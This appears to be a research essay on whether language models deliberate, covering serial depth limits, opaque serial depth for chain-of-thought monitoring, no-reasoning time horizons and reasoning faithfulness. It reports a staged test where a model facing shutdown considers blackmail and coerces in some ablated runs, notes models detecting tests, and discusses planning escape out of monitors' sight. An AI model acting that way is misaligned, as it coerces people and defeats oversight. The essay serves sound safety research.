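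The boundary between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't separates flexible from fixed uses of information. The ablation results suggest that this boundary doesn't match the one between deliberative and reactive processes. Two-step recall collapsed without the J-space, even though it doesn't involve considering alternatives. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions and find the odd one out, which do involve alternatives. It may solve those tasks by letting the options compete on strength, without working out what follows from each. Even so, needing the J-space doesn't show that a task involves comparison.

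The swap from France to China does not show deliberation either. The model can pass the same concept to whichever lookup the question requires, much as a calculator can square, halve or invert whatever number is on its display. Each of those operations is a reaction to its input. Flexible use does contribute a part that a deliberating system would need, a store that many processes can read.

Claude also seems able to hold an idea in the J-space without acting on it, which Sloman considers essential to "what if" reasoning. When the researchers planted "lightning" while Claude read a question about implanted thoughts, the word appeared in the answer only where Claude reported what it had noticed. In a related experiment, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing "France" from the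 early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to. But it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake in this task, because the model was using the idea of France to avoid saying it.

By contrast, the selection between two ideas in the test with blended countries was proto-deliberative. One country prevailed and the other faded, but the outcome followed the proportions of the blend, and nothing indicates that the model evaluated either country.

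A decision task comes closer to a real choice. The model saw a record of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the last result had made it "happy" or "sad". It then had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, and answer with one letter. Depending on the result, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space at the end of the prompt, and swapping them reversed the model's choice. Nanda found this especially convincing evidence of an intermediate step. But only the appropriate strategy was strongly present, and a simple rule of repeating after a good result and switching after a bad one would produce the same activity without comparing the likely results of A and B.

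In the most suggestive case, a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds out that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model writes anything, the lens shows "leverage", "threatening" and "solution", which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the model considered coercion and then rejected it. The lens also shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after the team removed the vectors for words like "fake".

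The list of words doesn't show whether the model weighed that option against others before it started writing. In its reasoning, the model explicitly wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs without the ablation and 3% with it. Nanda points out that making a model less likely to write such words will itself change what it does next. Much of the weighing may therefore have happened in the text.

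A forward pass may also have little capacity to weigh options. Claude could hold two simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, at the same token. When it had to hold one concept and do a sum, the two rarely appeared at the same token, and the lens ranked the sum's answer first less often than when the model did the sum alone. Working out the consequences of one option might displace the other, unless the model spread the work over several tokens.

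Butlin and colleagues say only that models "might" use the J-space to deliberate about options. The lens can't yet show whether changing an option's predicted outcome would change the choice, because it doesn't reveal which outcome belongs to which option.

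## Problems too long for a single forward pass

Claude has only a fixed number of layers to work on whatever it holds in its J-space during one forward pass. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps than any fixed number of layers can provide. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested current models on a simple problem of this kind. Each document gives the rooms of five people and lists up to 1,000 swaps in which two of them trade rooms. The model must then determine where everyone ends up.

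### Five people and four swaps

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve start in rooms 1 to 5, and four swaps follow.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
| Ana and Ben swap | Ben | Ana | Cara | Dev | Eve |
| Ben and Cara swap | Cara | Ana | Ben | Dev | Eve |
| Ana and Eve swap | Cara | Eve | Ben | Dev | Ana |
| Cara and Dev swap | Dev | Eve | Ben | Cara | Ana |

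Each row depends on the one above it, and the order of the swaps matters. If Ben and Cara had swapped before Ana and Ben did, the first three rooms would have held Ben, Cara and Ana after two swaps, instead of Cara, Ana and Ben.

Working row by row takes as many steps as there are swaps, but two people could save time by taking half the list each. One finds that the first two swaps send Ana to Ben's room, Ben to Cara's and Cara to Ana's. The other finds that the last two swaps exchange Ana with Eve and Cara with Dev. Combining the two summaries in order gives the bottom row of the table. With enough helpers, each round of combining halves the number of summaries, so n swaps take about log₂ n rounds, or about 10 for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, therefore grows with the list, though slowly.

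Some similar problems have a shortcut. If each line moved everybody the same number of places around a ring of five rooms, the order of the lines wouldn't matter, and one could add up the moves, divide by five and use the remainder. Lee notes that shortcuts of fixed depth exist for every family of rearrangements that mathematicians call solvable. The rearrangements of four objects are solvable but those of five aren't, which is why the problem has five people.

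### Counting steps in a model with 80 layers

Take a model with 80 layers, and let d(ℓ, t) be the largest number of layers that information can have passed through when it leaves layer ℓ at position t. Layer ℓ uses what layer ℓ − 1 produced at the same position and at earlier ones, so

d(ℓ, t) = 1 + max d(ℓ − 1, s), taken over all positions s ≤ t.

Every prompt token enters with d(0, s) = 0, so d(80, t) = 80 at every position, however long the prompt is.

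The stored keys and values don't remove this limit. Layer 40 can look up a result from 5,000 tokens ago, but at most 39 layers of computation went into that result. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer input as making the computation wider but not deeper.

Width still helps. An 80-layer model that had learned to do one round of combining in four layers could do 20 rounds. That is enough for about a million swaps, so in principle the model could easily handle a list of 1,000.

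Writing removes the limit of 80, because a written token brings the result of a whole pass back to the bottom of the network:

d(0, t) = d(80, t − 1).

An 80-layer model that writes 2,000 tokens can extend one path of computation through as many as 2,000 × 80 = 160,000 layers. But each token on that path can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ of a 100,000-token vocabulary), while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. The room problem fits within that limit, since five people have only 120 possible arrangements, which take 7 bits. A model that needs to pass on a complicated half-finished plan has to spread it over many tokens or leave most of it in the stored activations, where only the higher layers can use it.

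### What the theorems prove

Theorists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, networks of simple gates wired together without loops. A circuit's size is the number of its gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The theorems below use three classes of problems, all solvable by circuits whose size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

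- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make it possible to count.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The room problem is in NC¹ because the halving method solves it in about log₂ n rounds. In 1989 David Barrington proved that it is complete for NC¹, which means simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into the room problem. A fixed-depth circuit for the room problem would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class.

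In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies in TC⁰. They assumed a fixed number of layers, a context of polynomial length and numbers stored with about log n bits. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can solve the room problem at every length in a single pass, however it is trained. It might still solve the problem for every list that fits in its context, because the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail.

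Complexity theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but nobody seems to have proved it as of December 2026, even though AI systems have recently settled several famous problems in the field. Lee still called it a conjecture on 18 November. Six days later, in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that Anthropic's new proof about algebraic circuits offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

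Under the stricter assumption that every number has a fixed number of bits, the limit can be proved without a conjecture. Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that one pass can then solve only problems in AC⁰. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. That question can be turned into a room problem in which Ana and Ben swap rooms once for each 1, because they end up in each other's rooms exactly when the number of 1s is odd. The room problem is therefore outside AC⁰.

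Written steps make transformers more powerful, and Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) examines how the gain depends on the number of steps. The table combines their results with others from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

| Written steps | Bits per number | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Fixed | Only problems in AC⁰ |
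| None, or about log n | About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | About log n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | About log n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve while reading the input once. The room problem is a regular language with one state for each of the 120 arrangements, so one written step per swap is enough. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The results for n or more steps use idealized attention, in which a head spreads its weight equally over the positions that match best.

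Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits per number. With T written steps, and vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. When they trained models on composing permutations and other serial problems, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

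The limits hold for every transformer that fits the assumptions. The positive results are weaker in practice, because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

### Models fail long before the limit

Lee also gave models sequences of rearrangements of five items and asked for the final state. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, had to answer without visible reasoning, it got only 3 of 100 two-rearrangement sequences right. It usually repeated the last rearrangement as if it were the final state. Lack of depth can't easily explain these errors, since combining two rearrangements takes a single round. Lee warns that the theorem doesn't establish why models make errors on short inputs.

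The same model did much better when it wrote out its reasoning. It got 96 of 100 right with two rearrangements and all 50 right with 32, using about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement. It made more mistakes on longer sequences, and with 256 rearrangements it got the whole sequence right in only one of four attempts.

On the room problem, three of the ten models tested answered all five 1,000-swap documents correctly by reasoning in writing. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, roughly 30 per swap at every length. This is good evidence for the fifth criterion, continuing as long as the problem needs, though from only five documents at each length. Another model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every 1,000-swap document without giving an answer.

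The models could read the swaps but had trouble combining them. Lee asked seven models only to list who swapped with whom and used an ordinary program to track the rooms. All seven listed every swap correctly, so the program got every document right.

He and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly by training small transformers from scratch. The models had to find the combined result of a sequence of even rearrangements of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). Without written steps, they were accurate on short sequences but collapsed to guessing on longer ones, and models with more layers stayed accurate for longer sequences. Models that wrote one step per rearrangement solved every length tested, up to 128, but models that wrote fewer steps failed at some lengths.

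The theory from He and colleagues also explains why accuracy falls all the way to chance. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies only that a single forward pass must get some long inputs wrong. For the even permutations of five objects, He and colleagues use an earlier result to show that no TC⁰ circuit does noticeably better than chance on random long inputs. This result also depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, since otherwise a shallow circuit could get every input right.

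### Measuring depth without readable steps

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models, because a layer in one design may do more computation than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that people can read, such as written tokens. It is meant for developers who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought and want to know how much reasoning the model could do outside it.

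Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding up k numbers counts as log₂ k steps, in rounds of pairs like the swaps. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is usually impossible in practice, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

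where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, or nearly 190 operations for each of its 62 layers. Doubling the context adds only 20. A longer prompt does therefore add a little depth when one counts operations, because attention has to sum over more positions, but it adds no layers.

The measure depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a draft over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), DiffusionGemma's bound on this measure is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

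Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding whether a step counts as readable. Roughly, it does if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if the model's developers haven't since expanded its outputs beyond that material or made it treat them as another kind of data. The rule lets developers work out the depth of a planned model before they train it, but it also means that reasoning still counts as readable even if later training has made it unintelligible.

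By this measure, the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are at most twice as deep as GPT-4. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, so his statement suggests that this looping has added only moderate depth.

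### How long a task can models do without writing?

In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured what models can do without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, code and puzzles. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to the time people need for each question. The model's 50% time horizon is the time at which this curve passes 50%. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, with a margin of error from under 1 minute to about an hour.

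Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this trend with an earlier one for software tasks that models do with written reasoning. Horizons doubled every 182 days with written reasoning and about once a year without it. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because, according to the researchers, most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

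Astra's time horizon then rose above the trend. Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that horizons without writing could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

The figure of 15 to 40 minutes is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to show where it fails. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. It seems reasonable to assume that Astra would fail a four-day task without writing anything, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and it affects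 the result.

The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on this assumption.

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

A time horizon in minutes does not measure serial depth. People work mostly one step at a time, so a task may take them an hour because it has many parts, which a network could handle in parallel. They may also take a long time to remember facts that a model recalls at once. Sudoku and KenKen may remain hard because one entry often determines the next. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, much of the progress since GPT-4 must come from making better use of each layer.

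### Can a bounded pass deliberate?

A forward pass could deliberate within narrow bounds. One argument against this is that a pass ends after its last layer whether or not the question is settled, but people's deliberation has limits too, as when a juror must vote by five o'clock.

Following 1,000 room swaps involves no alternatives, so even the 27,661 tokens that Sonnet writes to do it are a chain of reactions, like the longhand sum. A much shorter problem can require deliberation. Suppose the rooms are in a row and, after the four swaps in the table, Ana may make one more swap to end up next door to Dev. Swapping with Dev would leave them at opposite ends of the row, and swapping with Ben or Cara would leave her too far away. Swapping with Eve would put her in room 2, next to Dev. Working this out means representing four possible outcomes and choosing between them, which is deliberation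 in Sloman's sense. But it needs very little depth, because a network could work out all four outcomes at once and then compare them.

A network needs little extra depth to consider more options if it has room to represent them. Looking further ahead takes more depth, because each move has to start from the result of the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard type of planning problem in which actions have uncertain results over many steps. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do "a lot of planning" in one pass. This doesn't rule out some planning within a pass.

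So the limit counts against a forward pass on the fifth criterion but isn't directly relevant to the other four. Written reasoning has limits too, as Nemotron's unfinished answers show, but a developer can raise a token limit without changing the model.

The time horizons don't show that a model deliberates without writing, either. One reader of the Astra estimate commented that a few minutes of planning are enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help. If Astra could do the same without writing, people who monitor its reasoning would miss it. But the horizon measures how hard a question Astra can answer, and Astra may answer hard questions without comparing options. Its 78% on chess puzzles is more suggestive, since people solve those by comparing moves. Researchers would have to examine Astra's internals to find out whether it does too,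 as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

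## Whether written reasoning decides the answer

A model that tracks 1,000 room swaps in writing could hardly get the answer without writing them out. On an easier question, it may have the answer before it starts to write, in which case the written reasoning doesn't change the answer. This affects where the boundary with deliberation falls, because a model that lists four options and discusses each in turn deliberates by writing only if its choice depends on the discussion.

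### Causing an answer and reporting its causes

Researchers often ask whether written reasoning is "faithful". The word covers two properties that can occur separately: the text causes the answer, and the text reports everything that caused the answer.

Whether written reasoning causes an answer is a separate question from whether it accurately reports how the model reached that answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, which leads the model to write an argument for B, and the argument leads it to answer B. The text caused the answer, but it leaves out the professor's opinion. Now suppose a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas in one forward pass, then writes out both steps, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, before it answers. The text is an accurate report, but the model would have answered "Austin" without it.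 Lanham, Chen and colleagues note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that reasoning that comes after the conclusion can still be faithful.

Experiments with hints test only whether the written reasoning is a complete report. Researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the model followed it, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which the output of reasoning models revealed the use of hints in less than 20% of samples. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. The two studies used different models and methods, and the method alone can change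 the result considerably. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two ways of scoring gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still rely on the reasoning it writes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that failed the hint test, replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But in an experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), most of the steps a model wrote had no real effect on its answer when the prompt suggested one. The model agreed with the suggested answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% when the prompt didn't suggest it.

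### Cutting, corrupting and removing the text

Researchers can test whether the written reasoning causes the answer by cutting it short, inserting an error or replacing it altogether. Lanham and colleagues did all three with a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predated today's reasoning models.

In one question, 30% of the fictional Huhulians own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. This error led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and to change its answer to 4.67%.

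The model's dependence on its reasoning varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly elementary science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Reasoning that changes answers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model depended on it more than it did on any other set except algebra.

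To check that any such test can detect reasoning after the fact, researchers need a known case of it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, created one by further training OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They gave it 5,000 worked examples for each of three tasks and stated the correct answer in every prompt. The model learned to write out a full solution to a problem whose answer it had already seen.

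Their measure, Necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, p_orig, with the probability when the prompt tells it not to reason, p_nec:

Necessity = (ln p_orig − ln p_nec) / −(ln p_orig + ln p_nec).

Necessity is 0.91 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without reasoning, and 0 if it stays at 0.9. On all three tasks, the model's score fell relative to a control model's as training continued. The control model was trained without the answers.

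This shows that the measure works in an easy case. The prompt still contained the answer when the researchers measured Necessity, so the model only had to copy it. An answer that the model has worked out internally might be harder to detect, especially if the model is only moderately confident in it before it writes.

### Answers that models hold before they write

Cox and colleagues looked for answers of this kind in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had instruction tuning but no special training in reasoning. They answered four kinds of yes/no question:

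- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima;
- whether a statement fits a description of how three things are ordered;
- whether an action is socially acceptable;
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the vectors from training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

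w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The score for a new question with vector x is the cosine of the angle between x and w, and higher scores predict "yes". The predictions were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it will answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

On each task, they also took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced the model's reasoning with either three dots or a lightly edited version that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

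| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The eventual answer was hardest to predict in logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most, raising the largest Gemma model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The low figures for removing the reasoning probably understate how much models depended on it, because a model that guesses on a yes/no question will repeat its earlier answer about half the time.

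On anachronism questions, models hardly needed their reasoning, but they usually followed a false version when given one. They seem to have already had an answer that the reasoning could still change. A model's own reasoning will seldom contradict an answer it already favours, so in ordinary use it may rarely change the answer.

A high AUC doesn't prove that the model has already decided. If the activity before the reasoning represents something like "impossible", that activity will predict the answer whether it determines the answer directly or the model reaches it through sound reasoning. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect such general concepts rather than a stored "yes" or "no".

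They therefore tried to steer the model away from answers it had got right by adding a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to w. The random pushes also changed many answers, up to about half, as one would expect if they left the model guessing.

In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer that this premise supported. In another, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment. They had another AI model classify the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 wrong answers that steering had produced. It found 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 108 texts with both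 false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and classified the other five as sound. When it repeated the task, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

The false premise in a confabulation could have caused the wrong answer, so the confabulations don't show that the answer came first. The non-entailments are more informative, since the answer changed while the text still supported the original one. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer.

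The effect was weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. The suggested explanation is that reasoning models settle most answers while writing, because training rewards text that leads to correct answers. This remains a guess, since only one such model was tested.

### Similar internal activity is weak evidence

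Checking whether a model uses the same internal concepts with and without written reasoning might show whether the reasoning decides the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning, using only questions on which both answers agreed. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

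Across five models and four sets of questions, the overlap between the two runs had a negligible to weak correlation with the size of this fall. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median fall 54% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so the shared features did matter to the answer.

Wang and colleagues treat a large fall as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. But they never changed the text, and a model that ignored its reasoning could produce the same result. Such a model would reach its answer the same way in both runs, so the runs would share the features that mattered. The experiment is more useful for judging whether the written reasoning is complete, because some of the important shared features corresponded to nothing in it.

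### Problems that models can't solve without writing

On some problems, a model is unlikely to have an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the three tasks they used for training.

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate | 18% | 100% |
| Calendar arithmetic | 15% | 93% |
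| Largest connected area of 1s in a grid | 18% | 92.5% |

These tasks were chosen for the large gap between accuracy with and without written reasoning, so the figures don't measure how common such problems are. But a model that gets 18% right without writing and 100% with it can't have computed most of the answers before it started writing. The gain doesn't prove that the content of the text matters, because writing also lets a model do more computation.

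Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the content matters. In *Thought Anchors*, they measured the effect of individual sentences. They took ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, averaging about 144 sentences.

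To test a sentence S, they restarted the model 100 times just before it and 100 times just after it. In the first set of runs, the model wrote a new sentence T in place of S and continued to an answer. They kept the runs in which T meant something different from S, and compared the final answers:

importance of S = D_KL[ p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if replacing the sentence leaves the distribution of answers unchanged.

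With this method, the model writes every sentence itself, whereas inserted errors may be unlike anything it would write. Each comparison also starts from the same text, and therefore from the same internal activity, so any real difference in the answers must come from what the model wrote next. Similarly, if a model solves a problem on half its attempts, its activity at the end of the prompt can't have fixed the answer, because that activity is the same every time.

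Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that turned back from an earlier approach, had the most effect on the answer. Recalled facts and calculations had less. With an older method, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations have the most effect instead. Both results make sense, because a calculation supplies the number the model needs to answer immediately, but a model that has chosen a plan will usually do that calculation anyway.

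The results come from only 20 pieces of reasoning by one model, on problems where its answer was uncertain. Sentences would probably matter less on problems it nearly always solves.

### Dependence on the text grows with difficulty

Lanham and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2023. Models were less likely to change their answers after reasoning when addition problems were easier. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 175-billion-parameter model to change its answer after reasoning.

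Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Changing numbers or operations in the step led Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school word problems and 64.5% of the time on harder, multi-step arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

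Some wrong answers on hard problems may have been new mistakes. But such mistakes can't explain most of the increase in Gemma, because errors expressed in words led to wrong answers on the same arithmetic only 18.6% of the time.

Difficulty also mattered among multiple-choice questions in the same format. In Gemma, errors changed the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the global facts category. Jia and Mu consider the differences between subjects their cleanest evidence. They measured difficulty by a model's own accuracy, so the result is about what is hard for that model.

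A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 followed the pattern less clearly. Errors changed its answers in 5.1% of school word problems, 2.7% of knowledge questions and 16.8% of hard reasoning questions. It was more accurate on the knowledge questions than on the word problems, which fits the pattern. But it was least accurate on the hard reasoning questions, and most errors there still didn't change its answers. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which may have taught the model to check its steps.

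In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty had an effect in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to identify the final answer in three ways: using a probe on the model's internal activity, making the model answer at once, and asking a second model whether the text so far had reached an answer.

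On general knowledge questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the text revealed a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the probe, which reads internal activity, and the second model, which reads the text, gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on the knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means that both gained accuracy at the same rate. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

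Much of the text was unnecessary for the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on the knowledge questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence preserved the same share of accuracy with half the tokens. So even when a model needs to reason in writing, it may continue long after the answer is clear.

These studies tested models well behind the current frontier. GPT-6 Astra can directly answer many questions that earlier models needed written reasoning to answer, so its written reasoning probably decides fewer of its answers on the same questions. But its users may give it harder questions.

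### When the text appears to weigh alternatives

On a history question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what the term "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues' probe estimated the model's confidence in option B at more than 90% before it wrote anything, and the estimate didn't change as it wrote. If the probe is accurate, the text describes a comparison of the options that played no part in the model's choice.

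On a question about the programming language Python, the model first favoured an answer that would have been correct in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3 and switched answers, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Realizations and changes of direction were about half as common per step in reasoning where the probe was confident throughout. They therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues did not find that either the text or the probe consistently changed first across models and tasks.

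The model's work on a problem from Bogdan and colleagues' study looks even more like deliberation. The task was to find how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, got 419,430, and calculated that this takes 19 binary digits. It noticed the conflict, rechecked its arithmetic and worked out that 20 was wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

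The text contains two candidate answers and an explicit comparison between them. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to earlier sentences, later sentences were affected, which showed that the model was storing information in the text for later use. For instance, the sentence in which it decided to recheck 20 affected the sentence explaining the mistake, 54 sentences later.

The decisive step seems to have come before the comparison. In the reruns, the model became much more likely to answer 19 as soon as it had written sentence 13. Forcing an answer at that point would not have revealed this, because the model had not yet done the calculation. To test whether the comparison itself mattered, researchers would have to change its result, for example by making the recheck support 20, and see whether the model's answer changed.

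Jia and Mu ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions. One error they used changed the written evaluation of a single option by wrongly ruling out the correct one. Gemma then answered wrongly in about 22% of cases on knowledge questions and roughly 32–44% on harder reasoning questions. The second range is probably too high, because people who checked a sample of the harder cases judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them.

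What a model writes about an option can change its choice. But a sentence that merely asserted a wrong answer with confidence had about the same effect as one that ruled out the right answer. The model may have followed the text without using it to compare the options.

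## Reasoning text that helps without meaning what it says

A model can depend on its written reasoning without using what the words mean. Each token in its context adds a position where the model can compute, and later positions can use the results. A row of dots between the question and the answer could therefore improve the answer, even though the dots contain no reasoning.

### Dots in place of reasoning

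Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that small transformers can learn to use dots in this way. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of items, each a short row of digits, and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both columns.

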